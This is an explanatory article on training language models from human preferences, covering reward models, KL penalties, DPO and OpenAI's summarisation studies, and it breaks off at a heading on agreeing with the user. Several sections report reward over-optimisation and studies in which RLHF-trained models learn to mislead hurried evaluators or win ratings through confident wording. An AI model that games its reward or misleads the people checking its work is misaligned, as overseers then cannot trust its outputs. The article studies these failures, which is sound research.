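# Training models on human preferences: effects on accuracy, robustness and interpretability, and what they imply for human attention as a training signal

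## How human judgements are turned into a training signal

Preference feedback is a method of training a machine-learning model on people's choices between its outputs. A judge reads two answers to the same question, or two summaries of the same article, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of output that judges pick. The full procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people have seen its results in chat assistants.

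Researchers first used human comparisons to train agents in simulated environments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the idea to a language model that continued stories and summarised text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries of Reddit posts, and later work has largely kept its pipeline.

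Researchers disagree more about what training on human preferences does to a model than about how to do it. Judges choose what seems better to them in the time they have, and a summary can seem better without being more correct. Some researchers also want to use records of where people look or what they highlight, which raises much the same doubt.

### Why imitation and word overlap fall short

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and so to every complete text. Supervised fine-tuning can teach it to summarise by raising the probability of summaries that people wrote. Stiennon and colleagues list several ways this training falls short of the goal of producing good summaries. The training objective does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, so making up a fact may be penalised no more than choosing a different synonym.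 The model also learns to imitate every example in the data, including careless ones. And during training the model always continues text that a person wrote, while in use it continues its own, so an early error can lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on.

Developers also used to train and grade summaries with automatic scores. The best known is ROUGE, which measures how many words and short word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference is "the dog bit the postman", the summary "the postman bit the dog" matches all five words and three of the four adjacent word pairs, though it reverses the event. "A pet attacked a mail carrier" is roughly right but shares no words with the reference.

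ROUGE can also misjudge real summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from a supervised model, ROUGE favoured the same one as the human labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained on human preferences, whose summaries were better, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The probability that the supervised model gave to each summary predicted the labellers' choices no better on those pairs.

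### Collecting the comparisons

People who could not write a good answer can often still tell which of two answers is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as one of the core reasons why preference data works. Comparing answers is also easier than scoring them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, and tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

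The process starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the policy (the model in training), the supervised model it started from, the original poster and various baselines, and sent them in pairs to paid labellers. Before reading the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have missed. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Ziegler's team had shown labellers four options at a time, to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more candidates.

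A preference judgement is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Judges also often disagree. In the summarisation data, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of pairs that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labellers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs. Disagreement was worse in the earlier project, where researchers and hired labellers chose the same one of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among researchers and 25% for guessing.

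### Fitting a reward model

The model produces a million or so outputs during training, too many for people to judge, so a reward model scores them instead. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually build it by adding one small final layer to a copy of the supervised model.

Since judges disagree, the link between scores and choices has to allow for chance. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depend only on the gap between their scores:

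$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then lowers the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output the judge chose and y_l is the one the judge rejected. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen summary at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge had picked the other summary, the gap would have been −1 and the loss 1.31.

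| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted chance of the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

When judges disagree, the gap between the two scores that minimises the loss depends on how they split. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A and 27 prefer B, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, about 0.58. A wider gap would reduce the loss from the 73 a little but increase the loss from the 27 by more.

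The gap therefore measures how strongly judges agree on which output is better, not how much better it is. A small improvement that every judge notices produces a large gap, while a serious error that judges overlook produces none.

The scores have no natural zero either, because adding the same amount to every output's score for a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

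### Optimising the policy under a KL penalty

With the reward model in place, the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm in both OpenAI projects was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The score arrives once, at the end of the whole summary. Left at that, the policy would chase the score wherever it led, so the reward includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

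$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's size. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary that the policy had made twenty times as probable as before lost 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points of reward.

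They use the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict human judgements. The reward model's scores may be unreliable on other kinds of text, which is how over-optimisation begins. In their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked judges only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

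The need for variety would remain even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie for first place. With the penalty, the best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

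The new probability of each output is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), meaning e to the power reward/β, and divided by Z(x), the total of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. On this view, preference training reweights what the model could already produce, so an output with zero starting probability would still have zero probability after training.

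The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose the starting model could write only two summaries of a post, A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes B about 40% of the time. With β at 0.5, it writes B about 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, the odds of B over A are multiplied by exp(20), close to 500 million, and the policy writes practically nothing but B. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73–27 split among judges, so at that setting a moderate majority preference becomes near-certainty in the model's behaviour. Actual training runs move towards the optimum but only approximate it, since they make a limited number of updates to a network that may be unable to represent it exactly.

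This mathematics applies whatever the source of the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective and the optimum are the same when the reward is an automatic check of correctness, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Preference training differs in that r comes from people's opinions.

The penalty slows the policy's drift away from familiar text but does not stop it, and developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, each time adding judgements of the policy's latest outputs. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the original model's outputs. The 2020 project instead alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining.

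### Dispensing with the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss contains only the policy and the starting model: −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]). Training on it raises the probability of chosen outputs (y_w) relative to rejected ones (y_l), with the largest updates where the policy currently ranks a pair the wrong way round. Developers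 no longer need to generate text during training, although, as Lambert recounts, the field took a while to find that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. DPO uses the same human comparisons as before, so a mistake that judges make consistently still reaches the policy.

### What is right, what judges say, and what a model predicts they would say

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that discussions of "human feedback" tend to conflate: correctness, which is what developers want; the verdict of a person with limited time; and the training reward, which is an easily computed automatic prediction of that verdict.

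In their reading task, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, while the study's evaluators had three minutes. In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Evaluators had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers therefore rewarded programs during training for passing the two simplest tests.

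That reward agreed with hurried human judges almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between one human and another (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49. A policy trained on such a reward learns what people approve of, and learns correctness only to the extent that approval tracks it.

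The two gaps need different fixes. More comparisons or a larger reward model can bring the predictions closer to the judges' preferences, but they don't make the judges more accurate. For that, the judges would need more time, more skill or better tools. The same judges also can't detect their own errors afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but not whether their judgements capture what anyone cares about.

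### Accuracy, robustness and interpretability

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are correct, or supported by the source text, by a standard other than whether raters like them. Judged quality is how good an output seems to the people who rate it. Some ratings fall between the two. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, asked labellers to rate each summary's "accuracy" on a seven-point scale, according to how far the post supported its statements. Such a rating is better evidence of accuracy than a general preference, but it is still an estimate by a person, who can miss things.

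Research papers also use "accuracy" to mean how often a reward model picks the same output as human judges on pairs held back from training. "Reward-model agreement" is a clearer name. If labellers agree with one another 72% of the time, a reward model that agrees with them 70% of the time does nearly as well as a single labeller. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model or the labellers are right.

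Robustness is how well a model's quality holds when conditions get harder. One source of difficulty is over-optimisation, in which training pushes a policy so far towards a learned reward that true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Another is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later, as when a model trained on Reddit posts has to summarise news. A third is deliberate changes to the inputs, such as rewording a question or adding an irrelevant sentence. A model can handle one of these well and another badly.

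Interpretability is how well people can tell what a model's output is based on. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it reports what determined the output, and it can be one without the other. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays might highlight a patch of lung to explain its diagnosis. If a radiologist finds the patch sensible, the explanation is plausible. But if the model was relying on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, the explanation is unfaithful. One way to check is to cover the stamp and see whether the diagnosis changes.

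### Recording where people look

A preference records which output won but not which words decided it. Lambert mentions feedback on individual tokens as a richer alternative that is harder to collect. Human attention signals similarly record which parts of an input a person looked at or marked as important. An eye-tracker can measure where a reader's gaze rests and for how long, a reader can highlight the phrases that settled a judgement, and an annotator can outline the region of a picture that answers a question. Each method yields an attention map, a set of weights over the words or image regions. Developers can supply this map as an extra input, so that the model receives, say, the reading time for each word along with the text. The model then needs those measurements whenever someone uses it, or else synthetic gaze, which another model predicts from the text. Alternatively, developers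 can add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective, to the main one: total loss = task loss + λ × (distance between the human map and the model's own map), where λ sets how much the match counts. This approach needs human maps only during training, but it relies on the stronger assumption that the model will do better, or become easier to understand, if its weights resemble a person's.

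## The case for preference feedback: learning to summarise

A reader who knows a Reddit post can usually tell which of two summaries of it is better, even though nobody has a formula for a good summary. Supporters of preference feedback argue that developers can use this ability to train for quality without first defining it or paying someone to produce it. The summaries that people dash off at the end of their own posts are often poor examples to imitate. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of its 2020 project, argues that developers usually want high-quality answers from a model rather than imitations of people. A model that has learned to predict what a person would say may, for example, make up facts when it is unsure.

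Ziegler and colleagues point out that preference training can correct mistakes that appear only when a model generates its own text, because judges read that text and can mark it down. Judges can also apply standards that word overlap doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which announced the earlier project, gives the example "Don't lie".

The method needed relatively few human choices when the task was one of style. Ziegler and colleagues took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and had it continue passages from books. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. When the researchers asked for vivid physical description instead, the figure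 was 86%. A model trained on 20,000 choices did about as well as one trained on 5,000.

In the same experiment, the researchers also trained a model to write happy continuations using an automatic reward, which was the score from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. A cheerful passage in a novel doesn't read much like a five-star product review, and the labellers knew that the researchers wanted cheerful fiction.

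### Labellers who rewarded copying

Summarisation took far more data, 60,000 four-way choices. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worryingly good, and when they looked at the summaries, they saw that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

They compared four versions of the model. For each, they read 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles and counted how many made only claims the source supported. The table gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

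| Training | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preferences | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 |
| Preferences only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 |

Copying kept the model's summaries accurate, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The versions that paraphrased often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. The version with both kinds of training still had the highest ROUGE score, although little more than a third of its Reddit summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying model to it on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. If accuracy matters most, the labellers' preferences were a better measure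 of quality than ROUGE.

But they also preferred a much cruder baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences. They chose it over the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles, and over the human-written summaries on 97% and 89%. The trained model was selective about what it copied. It reused the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so this selectivity didn't come from preference training.

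The instructions help explain the copying. Labellers had instructions to penalise information that did not appear in the text, but none to penalise copied sentences. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before preference training, and training reinforced this because the copied summaries were accurate. This doesn't explain why labellers also rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers judged to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that the labellers wanted to work quickly, and that picking whichever summary copied let them do so. The researchers inferred this shortcut from the results and did not observe it.

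The paper's agreement figures fit that explanation, though they are inconsistent. The main text gives 46% as the agreement rate between researchers and labellers. The appendix gives 46% as the rate between pairs of labellers, and 38% as the rate between researchers and labellers. If the appendix is right, the labellers agreed with one another somewhat more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. The margins of error are up to five percentage points, so the difference is only suggestive.

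Collecting labels during training made the problem hard to catch. The company that supplied the labellers had about 30 minutes to return each judgement. By the time its checks identified a careless worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that worker's choices. More labels would not necessarily have helped, because averaging removes random disagreement but not a shortcut that most labellers share. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe or correct a summary's flaws, since two people who disagree about which of two flaws is worse may still agree that both are real.

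### Changing how people judged

The earlier team had concluded that data quality was probably limiting its models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method and put much of their effort into the labelling. They collected judgements in large batches, which left time to check them. They also changed the labellers' incentives. According to OpenAI, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they did not earn more by working faster.

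The researchers also trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-to-one video calls and gave regular feedback. After reading many summaries themselves, they defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. By that standard, a sentence copied from the post is a poor summary if it leaves out the point of the story.

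Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons and 73% of those behind the main results. Neither number can be compared directly with those from 2019, because labellers then chose among four summaries instead of two. Other evidence suggests that the labellers had changed, since simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in the new evaluations, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred it to almost everything else.

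Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts rather than news stories because the main point of a post may come anywhere. News stories put the main facts at the top, so copying the opening is hard to beat, and even the new labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary supplied with it. The researchers started with a public collection of about three million posts with the posters' own summaries. They kept posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for testing.

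They gathered 64,832 comparisons on these posts and trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

### Results on Reddit posts

In the main test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones that the original posters had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summary 61% of the time, and the summary from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. These figures come from separate comparisons, but if the Bradley–Terry model held for whole systems as well as for single summaries, the small feedback model would win about two thirds of direct comparisons with the large supervised one.

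This is the central result for supporters of preference feedback. Making the supervised model ten times larger was not enough to match the posters' own summaries, but the smaller model surpassed them after training on readers' preferences. Size still helped, as the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of its comparisons.

Some of that success came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit. A longer summary has room for more of the story, so the preference is partly reasonable, but it muddies the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeller's choice from which system wrote the summary and from the ratio of the two lengths:

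$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} = a + b \, \log \frac{\text{length of model's summary}}{\text{length of poster's summary}}$$

P is the probability that a labeller prefers the model's summary, b measures how much extra length helps, and a measures that model's own advantage. When the two summaries are equally long, the ratio of their lengths is 1, its logarithm is 0, and only a remains. For the larger feedback model, the preference rate at equal length was about 65%. Length therefore explained roughly 5 of the 20 percentage points by which the model's preference rate exceeded 50%.

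A preference doesn't show what was better about the winning summary, so labellers also rated summaries on a 7-point scale for accuracy, coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary included), coherence (how easy the summary was to read on its own) and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

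Beating the posters' summaries is a modest standard, because the posters were Reddit users adding a line to their own posts, often as a joke or an afterthought. OpenAI says its models have probably not reached human-level performance. The 2019 model beat the posters' summaries 96% of the time, even though its developers thought the posters' summaries were better. The 2020 figures of 61% and 70% are stronger evidence despite being lower, because that year's labellers mostly agreed with the researchers about what made a good summary.

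### News articles without news training

A model that had learned only what works for Reddit posts should do badly on other text. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by giving their models news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The models' initial training on general text had included news, but all the human comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit.

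The feedback models wrote better news summaries than models trained on Reddit with supervised learning. The larger feedback model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained directly on news summaries. Its summaries were about half as long, which made a fair comparison difficult, so the researchers relied on 7-point ratings and looked at scores for each length. At equal lengths, labellers rated the feedback model's summaries above the human-written ones.

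That last result needs some care, since these labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The comparison with supervised training on Reddit is more informative. Both models had been trained on the same general text and then adapted to Reddit, but the one trained on preferences did better on news. It had apparently learned something about summaries in general from the labellers' preferences. However, news is only one new kind of input, and later studies have tested harder ones.

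The reward model also transferred to news summaries, for which it had received no human judgements. Given pairs of these summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter version matched a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as another labeller did (66.9%). The 1.3-billion-parameter version matched 62.4% of the time.

### When more reward stopped helping

In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues kept the input the same, unlike in the transfer tests, and varied how strongly they optimised the policy for reward. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some could move much further from the supervised model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

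Policies that had moved a little way from the supervised model scored higher with the reward model, and labellers preferred their summaries more often. As the policies moved further, their scores kept rising, but the labellers' preference for them levelled off and then fell. Among the policies furthest from the supervised model, reward was anti-correlated with preference, so higher-scoring policies tended to produce summaries that people liked less. Later experiments measured how this turning point shifts with the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

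*Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes examples of summaries from a policy optimised too heavily against the reward model. In one, a 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A reasonable summary said that a "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time" and asked whether it was too late. The over-optimised policy wrote about a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and ended with an obscene demand that somebody change a policy. Several of its other summaries end with much the same demand, whatever the post was about. Presumably no labeller had rewarded that phrase. The reward model had not been trained on anything like it but scored it highly for reasons nobody intended, so the policy learned to produce it.

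The best summaries came at a fairly high reward, roughly the level that only the top 1% of the posters' own summaries reached. The reward model could therefore guide the policy beyond most of the examples in the data, though not indefinitely. Developers need fresh human judgements to know when to stop optimising, because the reward keeps rising even after the summaries start to get worse.

An accident in the earlier project had shown how closely a policy can follow a bad reward. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained, and later suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like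 the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

ROUGE also fails when it is optimised strongly. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with the reward models using best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries of a post and they keep only the one that scores highest on a given metric. This needs no further training of the policy, and raising N makes the selection stricter. As N rose, quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE as the metric than with a learned reward model.

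This result also helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The main experiments used the two together. In best-of-N, the summariser stays the same and only the rule for choosing among its summaries changes. Choosing by the learned reward still led to better summaries than choosing by ROUGE, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better measure of quality, whatever algorithm uses it.

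### What the reward model could tell apart

A reward model that agrees with labellers about 70% of the time might have learned what makes a summary good, or only surface features that good summaries often share. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of summaries that differed in one known respect.

One set of summary pairs tested whether the reward models could tell who did what to whom. The researchers swapped the roles of people in the posters' summaries, so that a woman who had left her boyfriend became a woman whose boyfriend had left her. The two versions share nearly all their words, so the swap barely changes a word-overlap score. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the original 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%.

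In another test, labellers improved existing summaries by making the smallest edits they could. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the smaller model 79.4%. Small edits mostly leave length and style unchanged, so this is fairly good evidence that the reward models responded to meaning.

The reward models did worse when an improvement made a summary shorter. The larger model preferred these edits only 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred them 76.4% of the time. Labellers generally liked longer summaries, but they could usually tell when a cut had helped. The reward model learned their preference for length and applied it even where they would have made an exception. More careful labelling would not necessarily fix this, because the labellers already judged these edits better than the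 model trained on their judgements.

The two findings about length are consistent. The reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, and the policies trained on it wrote up to the 48-token limit. That cap restricted how much damage the bias could do.

Larger reward models and more data both improved agreement with labellers, though slowly. The researchers trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised agreement by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five points from data alone would require more than twenty times as many comparisons.

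The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, where ROUGE did no better than chance. People also find these pairs the hardest to choose between, because both summaries tend to be decent and to differ in small ways.

### What the study left open

The main weakness in the case for preference feedback is that Stiennon and colleagues did not compare it with supervised training on excellent summaries. They acknowledge this and give the expense as the reason. Their supervised models learned from the Reddit posters' own summaries, which were free but often mediocre, while their feedback models learned from comparisons that took thousands of hours of paid work. If the contractors had spent those hours writing excellent summaries, a supervised model trained on them might have closed some or all of the gap. The results therefore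 show that preference feedback beats imitation of casual Reddit summaries, but not whether it beats imitation of good ones at the same price.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how developers should divide a fixed budget for human data between demonstrations and preferences, using models of under 10 billion parameters. One of its tasks uses the comparisons from the 2020 project, but the demonstrations are again the summaries in the original Reddit collection. This task can show how to split a budget between the two existing kinds of data, but the Reddit summaries are not a substitute for summaries that trained contractors wrote carefully.

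It is also hard to say why the 2020 models did so much better than the 2019 ones. The later project had better-trained labellers, but it also used larger models, collected its data in batches and started from supervised models. In 2019, starting from supervised models had sharply reduced copying without any change in the labelling. The researchers give most of the credit to the quality of their data, and the higher ratings given to summaries that did not simply copy support this view. An experiment that changed only the labelling, with the same model and the same number of comparisons, would have shown how much the labelling contributed.

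The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the ratings make it look. In 2019, the researchers checked summaries themselves, though only 30 at a time. In 2020, the accuracy scores came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the models. If those labellers tended to overlook a certain kind of error, training would not have taught the policy to avoid it, and they would have overlooked it again when they rated the results. Labellers did catch some inaccurate summaries, but nobody measured how many they missed.

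The risk was probably moderate for this task, because a Reddit post takes a minute or two to read and a 48-token summary contains few enough claims that a careful person can check them all. OpenAI raises harder cases, such as answers that would take a lot of research to verify, and proposes giving judges tools to help them evaluate. It also mentions collecting edits and explanations as well as choices, which would record something about why one output is better than another.

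Agreement with researchers also has limits as a standard. It worked for summaries because the researchers had a reasonable idea of what they wanted and few people would object to it. OpenAI says its method trains for behaviour that developers have already defined and doesn't determine what that behaviour should be. Where people disagree about what a good answer is, the company suggests hiring labellers from the groups the technology will affect, instead of treating the researchers' opinions as correct.

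### How researchers judge summaries now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often use language models as judges alongside people or in place of them. They also tend to score qualities separately, as the 2020 project did in its ratings. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), for example, defines coverage as the share of a source's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's points that come from the source. A summary that gives two of ten key points and nothing else is perfectly faithful but covers little. Metrics built for one quality did not capture the other, so the large gain in coverage in 2020 is weak evidence on its own about how many false statements the models made.

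Judging faithfulness automatically remains difficult. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) studied short highlights that models wrote from hotel descriptions and reviews. It compared the errors that human annotators marked with the results of several automatic checks that needed no human-written reference summary. The best check had a correlation of 0.67 with the human judgements, which is useful for comparing systems but leaves many individual errors in doubt. Language models used as judges were consistently wrong in different directions, with some reporting too many errors and others too few.

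Model judges also tend to favour text like their own. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgements from nine models, of 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, choosing between human and machine-written summaries. The models preferred the machine-written summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer word sequences with the human ones. Word overlap can therefore help locate this bias, even though it failed as a measure of quality. A developer who trains a summariser on such a judge's choices would reward it for sounding like a language model.

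*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used both human and automatic judges to evaluate the output of five current models, and took steps to reduce the automatic judges' bias. Human-written summaries won between 70% and 95% of their comparisons with the models. The models came close on coherence and conciseness, and sometimes did slightly better, but fell behind on informativeness and faithfulness. These results don't contradict those of 2020, since the texts, models and human writers were all different, but they show how much a claim to have beaten human summaries depends on who wrote those summaries.

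## The objection that preference feedback rewards what looks good

The judges in the 2020 summarisation project were trained, read short posts and had no reason to hurry. Critics of preference feedback ask what happens when the material is harder and the judges have less time. Judges can see fluency, confidence and a friendly tone at a glance, but checking a fact may take several minutes and some expertise. Judges who can't check everything will tend to choose the answer that looks better.

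Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a bias that most judges share. The reward model learns the bias along with their sound judgments, and optimisation can then amplify it. The trained model can therefore learn to seem right more than to be right, even when every stage works as its designers intended.

### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower the overall score people give a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained.

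Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies (places where the text misreported something in the request) lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so the study provides little evidence about them.

Asking people directly about errors was not fully reliable either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced text lower more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although the prompt shown with a text doesn't affect whether the text is true or contradicts itself. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression first, which then influences their answers to specific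 questions. The same could happen with the separate accuracy ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the outputs with instructions that annotators couldn't see. One pair of instructions told the model to sound either assertive, persuasive and knowledgeable or cautious and uncertain. A second pair asked for either technical language or short words suitable for a child. Separate groups of annotators rated the quality of 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and scored how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. They used their own labels to estimate the true error rate, but acknowledged that these labels were not strictly unbiased.

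Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. They missed more of them in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. On that comparison, the crowdworkers had the two styles the wrong way round. (These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of outputs to 24%.)

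Complex language had a different effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex outputs, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed.

Quality ratings correlated more strongly with assertiveness ratings (0.68) than with complexity ratings (0.53). The correlation alone doesn't show whether confident wording leads to higher ratings or good answers tend to sound more confident.

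Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, including Cohere's Command 52B. But the models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Two of the study's three authors worked at Cohere. Still, Command's results suggest that a model can earn high ratings without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

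### Agreeing with the user

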